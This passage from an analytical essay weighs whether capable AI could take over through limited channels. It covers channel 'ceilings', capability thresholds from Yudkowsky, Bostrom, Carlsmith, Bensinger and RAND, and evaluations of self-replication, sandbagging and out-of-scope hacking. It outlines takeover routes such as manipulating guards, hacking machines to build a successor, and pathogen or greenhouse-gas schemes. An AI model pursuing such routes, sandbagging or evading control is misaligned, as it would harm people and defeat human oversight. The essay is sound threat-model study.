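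They also suggest getting around this by splitting the question into smaller problems. The chalk circle is easy to split, because researchers can test whether an AI can talk people into breaking a rule that protects nothing important, and they can study self-copying on an isolated network. Governments learned about nuclear war in a similar way, by testing single bombs in deserts and working out what hundreds would do to cities. The route that nobody foresaw, which is the open last item on the list, is much harder to study this way, and critics are entitled to give it little weight until someone provides an example.

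People who make decisions about AI can't always wait for such studies. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers routinely rely on imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert judgment, because doing nothing is also a choice. The lack of a decisive experiment therefore justifies uncertainty about the claim about channels, but it doesn't justify ignoring the claim.

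### What uneventful years show

No AI has taken over so far. How strongly this counts as evidence about the threshold depends on how likely a takeover would have been if the threshold were low.

Suppose you are sure that some channel has a threshold, and you think it is equally likely to lie in any of five bands of capability, so each band gets 20% of your belief. AI then advances through the two lowest bands and there is no takeover. Let q be the probability that, if the threshold was in one of those two bands, some system above it would have tried to take over by now and succeeded. The chance of a quiet period is then 1 − q if the threshold lies in the bands AI has passed, and 1 if it lies further ahead. By Bayes' rule, your belief that AI has already passed the threshold falls from 40% to:

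0.4(1 − q) / (0.4(1 − q) + 0.6)

| Probability of a successful attempt by now (q) | Belief that the threshold is in the two bands passed | Belief that it is in the three bands ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 94% |

Uneventful years nearly rule out a low threshold if q is 0.9, but they are almost no evidence against one if q is 0.05. They are therefore weak evidence unless capable systems had access to the channel and were trying to use it.

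This is awkward for both sides. Barnett and colleagues think that present AIs have no wish to take over. If so, q is low, and the lack of a takeover so far gives no reassurance about what a system with different motives could do through the same channels. People who think that AIs already want power should set q high, which makes the years without a takeover strong evidence that the threshold is still some way off.

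In a point-by-point reply to the Mechanize essay, the LessWrong user S.K. argues that no existing model could take over or survive without people, and that AIs would be unlikely to try unless they knew they could succeed. This explains why nobody has seen failed attempts, but if some systems are already above the threshold for takeover, it explains the absence of successful ones only if those systems have underestimated their own strength. If S.K. is right, the lack of attempts doesn't count against the theory that AIs would want power, but S.K.'s argument gives no support to the idea that the threshold is low.

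The example assumed that there is a threshold somewhere, so any probability taken from the lower bands had to go to the higher ones. With q at 0.9, two quiet bands raise the probability for each remaining band from 20% to 31%, and the next generation of AI looks more dangerous because the last one was harmless. The result is different for someone who starts with a 50% probability that there is no threshold and 10% for each band. With q at 0.9, the probability of no threshold rises to 61% after two quiet bands and 91% after all five. With q at 0.05, it is still only 51% after all five.

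Experience can therefore count against even the weakest reading of the claim, if AI systems are trying to take over. A proponent who responds by adding a sixth band is doing what the critics complain about.

### Observations that should change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an attempt to find observations that both sides would accept. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 experts in relevant fields who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. For eight weeks they looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would shift their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics.

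One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as replicating on its own and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics typically said that real demonstrations would change their views, though theoretical arguments had not. The concerned group would worry less if AI progressed for years without such a finding. Both groups could therefore name evidence against their own position, which weakens the charge of religious faith. But the institute expected one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

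Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the skeptics. They disagreed about what would follow, including whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI. In the terms used here, they differed less about c than about P(c, k). A group of 22 people can't represent expert opinion, especially since many of the concerned participants came through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy. But the result suggests that further evidence of rising capability will not settle the dispute.

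More useful tests would measure power directly and leave little doubt about whether the system was trying to gain it. Researchers could set up a small company, instruct an AI to gain as much control over it as possible, and let it communicate only by text with employees paid to resist. After a month they would count the accounts, budgets and decisions that the AI controlled. If they repeated this with each new generation of models and rated the same models on unrelated tasks, they would get a rough curve of P(c, k) for small amounts of power. Experiments on persuasion already cover a small part of this.

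Skeptics should become more worried if AI systems' control over employees in laboratory tests rose steeply from one model generation to the next, and more worried still if it kept rising after the employees had learned the usual tricks. Outside the laboratory, the strongest evidence short of a takeover would be a system that used text to obtain money or authority its operators had not granted, and kept it when they tried to take it back.

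Proponents should become less worried if the models' control over a small company leveled off for several generations while their other scores kept rising. The case for less worry would be stronger if researchers could find the cause, such as approvals that no message could speed up, and if stronger models with every incentive to win met the same obstacle. Neither result would be final, because what happens in a small company may not happen in a society. But if a proponent had predicted steep gains and none appeared for several generations, that prediction would have failed a fair test.

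## What an unlimited mind could get from a limited channel

Suppose the critics are right that proponents take "sufficiently capable" to mean a mind with no cognitive limits, one that considers every option, never reasons badly and needs no time to think. Such a mind would still have to act through its channel, so its success would depend on who reads its messages and what those readers can do. Even this mind would fail if the channel were narrow enough, but it is hard to tell whether a given channel is narrow enough.

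### The ceiling of a channel

The ceiling of a channel is the highest probability of a goal over all the messages that the channel permits, given how the listeners respond. Let M be the set of permitted messages, r a possible response, and G the goal. Writing Pr for probability:

ceiling = max over m in M of Σᵣ Pr(r | m) × Pr(G | r)

For each message m, the sum is the total, over all responses, of the chance of that response times the chance that the goal G then comes about. The ceiling is the largest of these sums. It doesn't depend on capability (c in the earlier formulas), so a more capable system may get closer to the ceiling but can't pass it. If G is "the system gains overwhelming power" and the ceiling is 1%, no system has more than a 1% chance of success.

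Suppose a company's board asks an AI adviser which of three plans to adopt, and the adviser can answer only A, B or C. The adviser's own goal has a 2% chance of being achieved under plan A, 5% under B and 9% under C. If the board always follows the advice, a perfectly intelligent adviser names C and gets a 9% chance. An adviser that answers at random gets about 5.3% on average, so perfect intelligence adds less than four percentage points. A human who knew which plan best suited the goal would do just as well as the perfect adviser.

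The ceiling also depends on the listeners. Suppose the board distrusts the adviser, rejects whichever plan it names, and picks at random between the other two. Naming C now gives the goal a 3.5% chance, naming B gives 5.5%, and naming A gives 7%. A perfect adviser therefore recommends A, the plan least likely to achieve the goal. The board's distrust lowers the ceiling by two percentage points, while a trusting board that had already ruled out plan C would lower it by four.

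Heninger and Johnson give two reasons why a superintelligence might do a task little better than people. People may already do it almost perfectly, or it may be too hard for any mind to do well. They concentrate on hard tasks and on chaos, in which tiny uncertainties grow so quickly that no mind can predict systems such as the weather in detail far ahead.

### Free text and long conversations

If the adviser can write whatever it likes, it can propose a fourth plan that gives its goal a 40% chance, or write something that a director forwards to an engineer. The ceiling was 9% only because the board had drawn up the plans itself and the adviser's answer had no effect except to choose among them.

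With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 characters, or about 10¹⁴³¹. That number is finite, and no probability exceeds 1, so the ceiling is finite too. But nobody can calculate it, because that would require knowing how the listeners would respond to every message, and people have seen responses to only a tiny share of them.

The calculation is harder still for a conversation, because the adviser chooses each message after reading the last reply. The maximum is now over strategies, each of which specifies the next message for every possible history of the conversation. One strategy might be to find out what each director worries about and give excellent advice for a year before asking for anything. The listeners also learn, and they may compare notes or stop reading.

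Experiments can only raise the lower bound on the ceiling. If someone finds a message that works 30% of the time, the ceiling is at least 30%. Ten thousand failed messages don't prove that the ceiling is low, since the next one might succeed. To establish an upper limit, people have to restrict the messages or how listeners can respond, as the board did with its three plans.

How much an AI could achieve through a limited channel is unknown, and both sides are tempted to assume an answer. Yudkowsky's warning that "bounded" does not imply "small" applies to critics who assume the limit is low, but the assumption that an AI would be nearly certain to succeed is no better supported.

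The formula also favors the adviser by assuming that it knows exactly how the listeners would respond to each message, and so picks the best one. A mind with unlimited reasoning but little information might pick the wrong one. What it could achieve therefore depends on how much it can work out from what it has seen.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is set in a world where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern, at one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a kind of picture, and a new picture arrives every ten years. Physicists work out a theory of the world in the pictures, and by the fourth picture they have little left to correct. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using the evidence of the senses efficiently. Yudkowsky writes that a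 superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, "as a hypothesis" by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one.

Yudkowsky accepts that, in theory, one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. This limit is very loose. Twenty perfectly informative bits could single out one hypothesis in a million, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits. If the basic laws of physics can be written down in a few thousand bits, the amount of data is not the obstacle.

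The computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the obstacle is the kind of data. As titotal reads him, Yudkowsky makes two claims. The AI would give a high probability to Newton's physics, including the law that masses attract each other, after seeing three frames of the apple. It would give a fairly high probability to general relativity after seeing one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass. Yudkowsky may have meant only that the AI would think of the equations, as mathematicians think of geometries with 57 dimensions, but titotal answers that a monkey at a typewriter could produce them too. Titotal argues that what matters is whether the AI could use the knowledge to achieve anything.

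titotal grants that the first few frames would teach the AI a great deal. Two frames of a slightly rotating apple could reveal a solid object in three dimensions, and a third could reveal that its speed is changing. But frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. A 400-megapixel photograph of a pitch-black room, taken with the lens cap on, contains plenty of bits and hardly any information.

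The frames also don't isolate gravity. According to Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. The webcam shows the apples accelerating downward, not toward each other, which is evidence against Newton's law for a viewer who has never heard of the Earth. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

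Many other theories also fit the frames. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, objects might have an invisible charge, or the camera might be on a steadily accelerating spaceship. Newton's theory requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, so a mind that prefers simple explanations would rank it low. titotal then reveals that the two pictures in the post are computer graphics, made with software that includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

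Bayes' rule shows why more thinking would not help. For two theories H₁ and H₂ and data D:

Pr(H₁ | D) / Pr(H₂ | D) = [Pr(H₁) / Pr(H₂)] × [Pr(D | H₁) / Pr(D | H₂)]

If both theories predict the frames equally well, the last factor is 1 and the odds between them are the same as before the first frame. Unlimited computing power lets a mind work out each theory's predictions perfectly, but it can't make those predictions differ.

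This defeats the claim as titotal reads it. Yudkowsky's actual claim is weaker. It only requires general relativity to be on the list of theories under consideration, which seems possible. One of titotal's rival theories, that the camera is accelerating, helps here, since Einstein began from the idea that a person in a closed room can't tell gravity from steady acceleration. But the list would also include accelerating cameras and simulated apples, and an AI could not build much on it.

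Real AI systems have far more data than three frames, as titotal acknowledges. They have read the results of centuries of experiments, so they can know physics. The need for suitable observations matters most for facts nobody has recorded, such as how a particular guard will react to a particular message, or whether an untried molecule will work as intended.

### "The secrets of DNA" in a week

*That Alien Message* ends with a takeover. The people in the story work out that they live in a computer simulation run by slow and rather stupid aliens. They talk the aliens into giving them internet access, then solve the aliens' version of protein folding. After that they follow much the same nanotechnology route as the system in *AGI Ruin*, tricking a stranger into mixing vials that came in the mail.

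All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, who think about 60 billion times faster. Yudkowsky chose that ratio for the story, so the three days are not evidence about how quickly a real AI could develop nanotechnology. Even these humans don't deduce everything from first principles, since they learn much of the aliens' physics from the aliens' papers and experiments.

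In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares offer a "best wild guess" that a real-world superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA", after which it could design genomes for new forms of life. They think understanding the language of DNA and RNA is a harder part of custom biology than making the tools. As proof that nature allows such things, they point to trees, which are self-replicating factories that turn air into wood.

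In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the book for Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says he thinks its own early chapters count against this guess. In those chapters, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow AI models instead of crafting them, and so can't predict what goals the models will have. They compare this to evolution, where nobody, however clever, could have predicted specific results such as the peacock's tail. Lee believes that living things will always be too complex for anyone to understand and control fully, and that even a superintelligence would at some point have to run experiments, which are slow and often go wrong.

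The inconsistency is less serious than Lee suggests. Predicting what evolution will produce means picking out one result from a huge number, most of which depend on accidents. A designer has an easier job because they can discard every design whose behavior is hard to predict and keep one that works reliably.

Lee's point about experiments is stronger, and it is much the same as titotal's point about observations. AlphaFold 2 gives both sides some support. It predicts the shapes of proteins that nobody has measured, so a good model can replace a lot of laboratory work, but it learned to do this from shapes that laboratories had measured over decades. A week of thinking might be enough where such records exist, but otherwise someone has to grow the organism and see what happens. Better thinking could reduce the number of trials but, as Kelly pointed out, it can't speed up the cells.

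Even if the guess is right and an AI could understand DNA in a week, it might need longer to produce a working organism. It is also unclear what would count as having cracked the secrets of DNA. People could test a prediction of what share of an AI's designs for a particular type of organism would work the first time anyone built them.

### Whether a foothold needs human industry

Even if the AI had a good design and a person willing to mix the vials, a few self-copying machines in a dish would not be an industry, and the AI would still depend on people for chips and electricity. Lee gives the example of Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, physicists who helped the United States build the atomic bomb. Their ideas were useless until the government mobilized vast resources to enrich uranium, and political leaders stayed in charge throughout. One of Lee's readers asks whether a superintelligence could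 carry out a takeover with existing energy supplies, or whether it would have to spend a decade fighting for permission to build another 100 gigawatts, as human data-center developers do.

The formula for the ceiling counts human industry as part of the listeners' response. People build power stations when someone gives them money and a reason, and they need not know who is ultimately paying. An AI's dependence on industry therefore does not protect us from it if people continue to serve it. But *AGI Ruin* describes an AI whose power is "independent of human infrastructure", and dependence on industry is a serious obstacle to that outcome because the AI's foothold would have to grow into an industry by itself.

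Such growth could in principle be fast. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, and 60 doublings would turn it into a tonne. At one doubling an hour, that would take two and a half days, though real bacteria run out of food long before then. But a tonne of bacteria can't make a computer chip. Bacteria and trees show that physics allows machinery to copy itself, but not that such machinery could replace the factories an AI depends on, or that anyone could design it without many failed attempts. Until an AI had machinery that could replace those factories, killing its human suppliers would also mean shutting itself down, so it would have a strong reason to keep them alive and working.

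### Limits from computational complexity

Some critics look to mathematics for a limit on every mind. Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The traveling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through n cities. The best exact methods take roughly 2ⁿ steps, so each extra city roughly doubles the work. This growth limits what any physical machine can solve, though it would not limit a truly unlimited mind.

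Ramez Naam has argued that designing intelligence may be a problem of this kind. Even if the difficulty grows only as the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a system only √2 (about 1.41) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that the AI could easily get a system at 100% of its own level by copying itself.

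Gwern also reconstructs the general argument, which is that most tasks that matter are computationally hard, and even the best machine can solve hard problems only when they are small. It concludes that an AI would solve only slightly larger problems than humans can, and would gain only slightly more from doing so. Gwern rejects nearly every step. Proofs of hardness usually concern perfect answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. Programs have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had found a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

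Gwern also replies that complexity theory ignores raw speed, which can differ enormously between two machines that face the same growth in difficulty. Extra speed helps less with truly exponential problems. If each added city doubles the work of finding the shortest route, a machine that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more cities in the same time.

Changing a problem is often more useful than solving it as given. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can work well once someone paints lines on the floor. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency reads encrypted messages by tampering with computers during shipping, tapping cables and stealing keys, and seldom needs to solve the mathematical problem behind the encryption.

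An AI that advises people by text similarly needs only a message that is good enough, not the best of 10¹⁴³¹. Complexity may keep a real machine far short of what its channel allows, but it doesn't change that limit. Complexity matters most where a near miss is worthless, as with a decryption key that is wrong by one digit. Even then, the AI may be able to write to the person who has the key. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem quickly, as long as their rules of thumb were better than ours.

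### What the proofs of 2026 changed

Gwern also warned that some of these barriers rest on conjectures, and that a conjecture most experts believe can turn out to be false. This happened in October 2026 to the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero.

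OpenAI published a method in which the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, roughly as n × log log n / √(log n). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found its core on October 16, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input.

Neither result makes 3-SAT easy. A refutation of this kind concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so the advantage may appear only at enormous sizes. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated where it appears for OpenAI's method. On every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, the method just tries all the possibilities. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could store an input large enough to benefit.

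The new method doesn't carry over to most other hard problems either. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that translating the traveling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. He also cautions that many other hardness results assumed the hypothesis and have now lost that support, though they aren't necessarily false.

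The larger question of P versus NP was still open at the end of November 2026. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, where "easy" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) said that a solution could put everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets at risk. That would require a method that is fast in practice, as well as a proof. A problem that can be solved in n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as easy, but a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is slower than one that takes 2ⁿ steps until n reaches about 1,000, when both need around 10³⁰⁰ steps.

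AI models have confirmed another limit. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent, a sum of certain products of the numbers in a square grid. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that any way of computing the permanent of an n × n grid by addition and multiplication needs more steps than any fixed power of n, once n is large enough. Even an unlimited mind could not find a shortcut that avoids this.

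Yet this theorem doesn't prove that any particular calculation is impractical. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the proven minimum is less than exponential, while the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps. For a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, Anthropic's formula gives a minimum of about three million steps if its unspecified constant is 1, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. The best known method would need about 10³⁰¹ steps. Nobody has proved where the true minimum lies between those two numbers.

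## Attempts to say how capable is capable enough

Real machines reason imperfectly, so they will fall short of what their channels allow. Whether one could still take over depends on where the capability threshold lies, and philosophers, AI researchers and institutions have proposed a number of thresholds since 2014. A useful threshold is defined without mentioning takeover, because otherwise the claim that a system past it could take over would be true by definition. Testers also have to be able to tell that a system has reached the threshold before the system does any damage. If a proposal meets both conditions, it makes sense to ask how close the AI systems of late 2026 are to it.

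### Thresholds that name a deed

In point 3 of *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI hosts on its website, Yudkowsky gives five examples of a dangerous level of intelligence:

- (a) a system that can build a nanosystem, and whose operators have authorized it to build one
- (b) a system that can build a nanosystem, get onto the internet without permission and pay a person to put the ingredients together
- (c) a system that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it manages to hack
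- (d) a system that can treat humans as "manipulable machinery" and has any two-way contact with them
- (e) a system that can improve itself enough to do (b) or (d)

Examples (a), (b) and (c) name specific achievements, so they don't assume takeover, though someone still has to argue that a nanosystem or a smarter successor would lead to takeover. Example (d) matters most for a channel that carries only text, but it also comes closest to assuming takeover. To make (d) testable, a proponent would have to replace the metaphor with a number, such as the share of trained guards who break a rule after chatting with the system for an hour.

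The only conclusive test of (a) or (b) is to let a system build the nanosystem. Example (c) is easier to test, because testers can study its two halves separately. They can measure hacking on an isolated network and how much an AI contributes to building its successor in an ordinary laboratory.

AI systems are already strong at hacking. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI also tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task go beyond their authorized target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Since Astra is the better hacker, the drop probably reflects a change in the model's tendencies rather than its abilities.

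On the second half of (c), *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check these figures well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Even if the estimate is right, those AI systems had a large company's computers and human researchers to work with. A system that fits (c) would have to manage on stolen machines without anybody noticing.

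### Thresholds that compare AI with people

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization at that task. A system might not need to start with all six, since one that is good enough at improving itself could acquire the others.

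Bostrom's list of superpowers doesn't mention takeover, except that it counts overcoming intelligent opposition as part of being good at strategy. No AI system has a superpower in his sense, and testers would have trouble recognizing one that did. A perfect score on a hacking benchmark shows that the benchmark has become too easy, but it is weak evidence of how the system would do against all the world's security teams working together.

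The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set a lower bar in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). As *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his definition, an AI has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, "grant significant power in today's world". The examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Power is only a criterion for choosing the tasks, which testers can then measure one by one. Chess, for instance, doesn't qualify because even the world champion gets little power from it.

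It isn't clear whether today's systems meet Carlsmith's threshold, because "some set of tasks" could mean two tasks or twenty. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and OpenAI reports that it has helped solve long-standing open problems. If mathematics and hacking are enough, AI has already reached the threshold, and people are still in charge. That would show that a system can reach a threshold of this kind without being able to take over. It would not refute Carlsmith, who treats advanced capability as one premise among several. Others are that the systems plan, that they understand what they would gain from having power over people, and that some of them will seek it on a scale that disempowers everyone.

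In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI sets the threshold at "STEM-level AGI", a system that can reason about all the hard sciences as well as people can. He expects people to build such a system before they build AI that can, for example, perform open-heart surgery with a high success rate in an ordinary, messy operating room, or match smart humans across all the work they do in a particular hard science.

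Bensinger's threshold is the clearest of these because it doesn't mention power and could be tested by a hospital or university department. AI systems haven't reached it. They are probably closest in mathematics, if that counts as a hard science, but mathematicians also choose which problems are worth working on, and models are weaker at such judgments.

Bensinger also expects STEM-level AGI to vastly outperform human scientists almost immediately after it reaches the threshold, much as Go programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest within a year. He points out that human brains did not evolve for science and can barely multiply two small multi-digit numbers. Speed, mathematical skill or extra hardware might each be enough for a machine to overtake people, so it would stay near the human level only if all of them failed. The record since 2023 fits this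 expectation better in mathematics than elsewhere. Models have passed most human experts at solving stated problems but remain below ordinary staff at some other parts of research, so there may be no particular day when STEM-level AGI arrives. Bensinger's further claim that superhuman scientific ability confers a decisive advantage is about P(c, k), and no test of scientific ability can confirm it.

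Yudkowsky and Soares require more capability than Bensinger does, defining superintelligence as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Their definition also doesn't mention takeover, and testers could check it by sampling a wide range of tasks. Today's systems don't meet this definition. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do in their jobs, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

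### What an AI would need to cause a particular harm

A team at RAND, the American research organization, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

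Two routes looked possible, though immensely difficult. The first was a combination of pathogens, which could kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would also have to deal with communities that isolated themselves. According to the RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable, the AI would have to be capable of "acquiring, designing, processing, weaponizing, and deploying pathogens". The second was to make a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year.

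The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it met four requirements. It would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society collapsed. The first is a goal, not an ability. The second, control of systems such as chemical plants, is a form of power, so requiring it doesn't settle how intelligent an AI would have to be to gain it. The other two are abilities. Testers can study persuasion and concealment beforehand, and no present system could keep going for long without human technicians and power stations.

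RAND's threshold is higher than a takeover requires, because an AI that ruled through loyal or deceived people would not need to kill them or to survive without them.

Lists of abilities that could undermine human control are more relevant to takeover. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large panel of experts, named about ten in January 2025, including an AI's ability to deceive, persuade, understand its own situation, hack, copy itself to other computers and develop new AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, citing the safety report, finds growing evidence for all the abilities on its own list but judges them still insufficient for a loss of control. It suggests tracking precursors such as self-copying and resistance to shutdown, and warns that success at one of these is evidence only about that component.

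Testers already measure several of these components. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) covers tests of self-replication and of "sandbagging", in which a model does badly on purpose. It finds that some of the abilities a model would need to evade control are improving. But nobody has said what combination of scores would be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that setting thresholds for risks that affect a whole society is challenging, and that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. Models also increasingly recognize tests and behave differently in them.

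AI companies have to set capability thresholds because their safety policies promise extra precautions once a model reaches certain levels. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Experiments can measure how much a model changes beliefs but not the severe harm that might follow, so the company has to decide how large a change in an experiment is enough to expect that harm.

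OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets a numerical threshold. One way for a model to reach the "Critical" level of self-improvement is to produce a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. If METR is right about Anthropic, the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which is well short of five times as fast, though the two companies start from different baselines. OpenAI's threshold is easy to check, but it doesn't measure how close models are to takeover, since a company could reach it while every model did as it was told.

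| Proposed threshold | Free of takeover? | Measurable beforehand? | AI systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's (a) and (b): building a nanosystem | Yes | Hardly; the real test is the dangerous act | Not reached |
| Yudkowsky's (c): a smarter AI on hacked machines | Yes | Yes, in separate halves | Strong at hacking; AI research still involves people |
| Yudkowsky's (d): humans as machinery | Barely | Only once someone sets a success rate | Unclear |
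| Bostrom's superpowers | Mostly | No; the comparison is with all of civilization | Not reached |
| Carlsmith's advanced capability | Mostly | Yes, task by task | Reached in mathematics and perhaps hacking |
| Bensinger's STEM-level AGI | Yes | Yes | Not reached |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's superintelligence | Yes | Largely | Not reached |
| RAND's requirements for extinction | No; one is control of physical systems | In part | Not reached |
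| Abilities that undermine control | Mostly | Yes, but not the combination | Growing, but insufficient |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation level | Yes | In part | Depends on how much persuasion counts |
| OpenAI's Critical self-improvement | Yes | Yes | Probably not reached |

The thresholds that are easiest to measure lead least directly to takeover, and there is no agreed test for Yudkowsky's (d), which leads there most directly.

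### Why one number is probably not enough

The any-channel argument's formula represents capability as a single number, c, but the proposals divide it into several abilities and differ on how these combine. In RAND's analysis, an AI fails if it lacks any one of the requirements. Bostrom thinks a single outstanding ability could be enough if the system can use it to acquire the rest.

Suppose an AI could gain power through a chat window in two ways. One requires a score of 8 out of 10 in persuasion and 6 in concealment, and the other requires 9 in hacking and 7 in concealment.

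| System | Persuasion | Hacking | Concealment | Average | Routes open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 | None |
| B | 8 | 1 | 6 | 5 | Persuasion |

System A is more capable on average and outstanding at two of the three abilities, but its operators catch it on either route. System B could succeed despite a much lower average. A developer who tested only the average would put the precautions on the wrong system. In this example, the threshold depends on how a system's abilities combine, and several different combinations can reach it.

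A single number may still be good enough for rough forecasts. If all three abilities rise together with each generation, a system that is well ahead on average will soon have no weak spots. Bensinger would add that people are likely to build general reasoners before they learn how to build narrow systems for the same hard tasks, and a general reasoner tends to be good at many things. A system that can improve itself might also fix its own weaknesses. The profile of separate abilities matters most in the next few years, while models can be superhuman at one task and worse than a new employee at another.

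### How the threshold moves

The researcher Kaj Sotala argued in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) that the ability an AI needs depends on its circumstances. Even a perfect description of an AI's abilities would therefore not show whether it was capable enough. Sotala distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough to dominate the world, from a major one, which takes less ability and is enough to cause a catastrophe with at least ten million deaths. An AI also needs less ability if people release it themselves, for instance because a company wants the profit or fears that a competitor will move first. The Singapore Consensus contains a similar warning, that people could lose control by deliberately releasing highly independent systems.

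Sotala's view answers the critics because it means that "sufficiently capable" need not mean nearly omnipotent. A mediocre system that already controls a power grid may be more dangerous than a brilliant one that has to ask for control. But proponents who accept this view can no longer say how capable an AI must be without also specifying its channel and surroundings.

Defenders can raise the threshold. The UK institute found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they did for a model released six months earlier. An attacker who could get past the older model's safeguards might well have given up on the newer one. Still, the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. These safeguards are against human misuse, but security teams can similarly use AI to repair software before another AI attacks it.

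When AI reaches the threshold therefore depends on how fast both AI and defenses improve. For example, AI that is 20 points short on some scale of hacking skill and gains 10 points a year would reach the threshold in two years if defenses stayed the same. If better defenses raise the threshold by 6 points a year, the gap closes by only 4 points a year and AI takes five years. If they raise it by more than 10 points a year, AI never reaches it. Kraus had something like this in mind when suggesting that cheap models could monitor a suspect system's messages.

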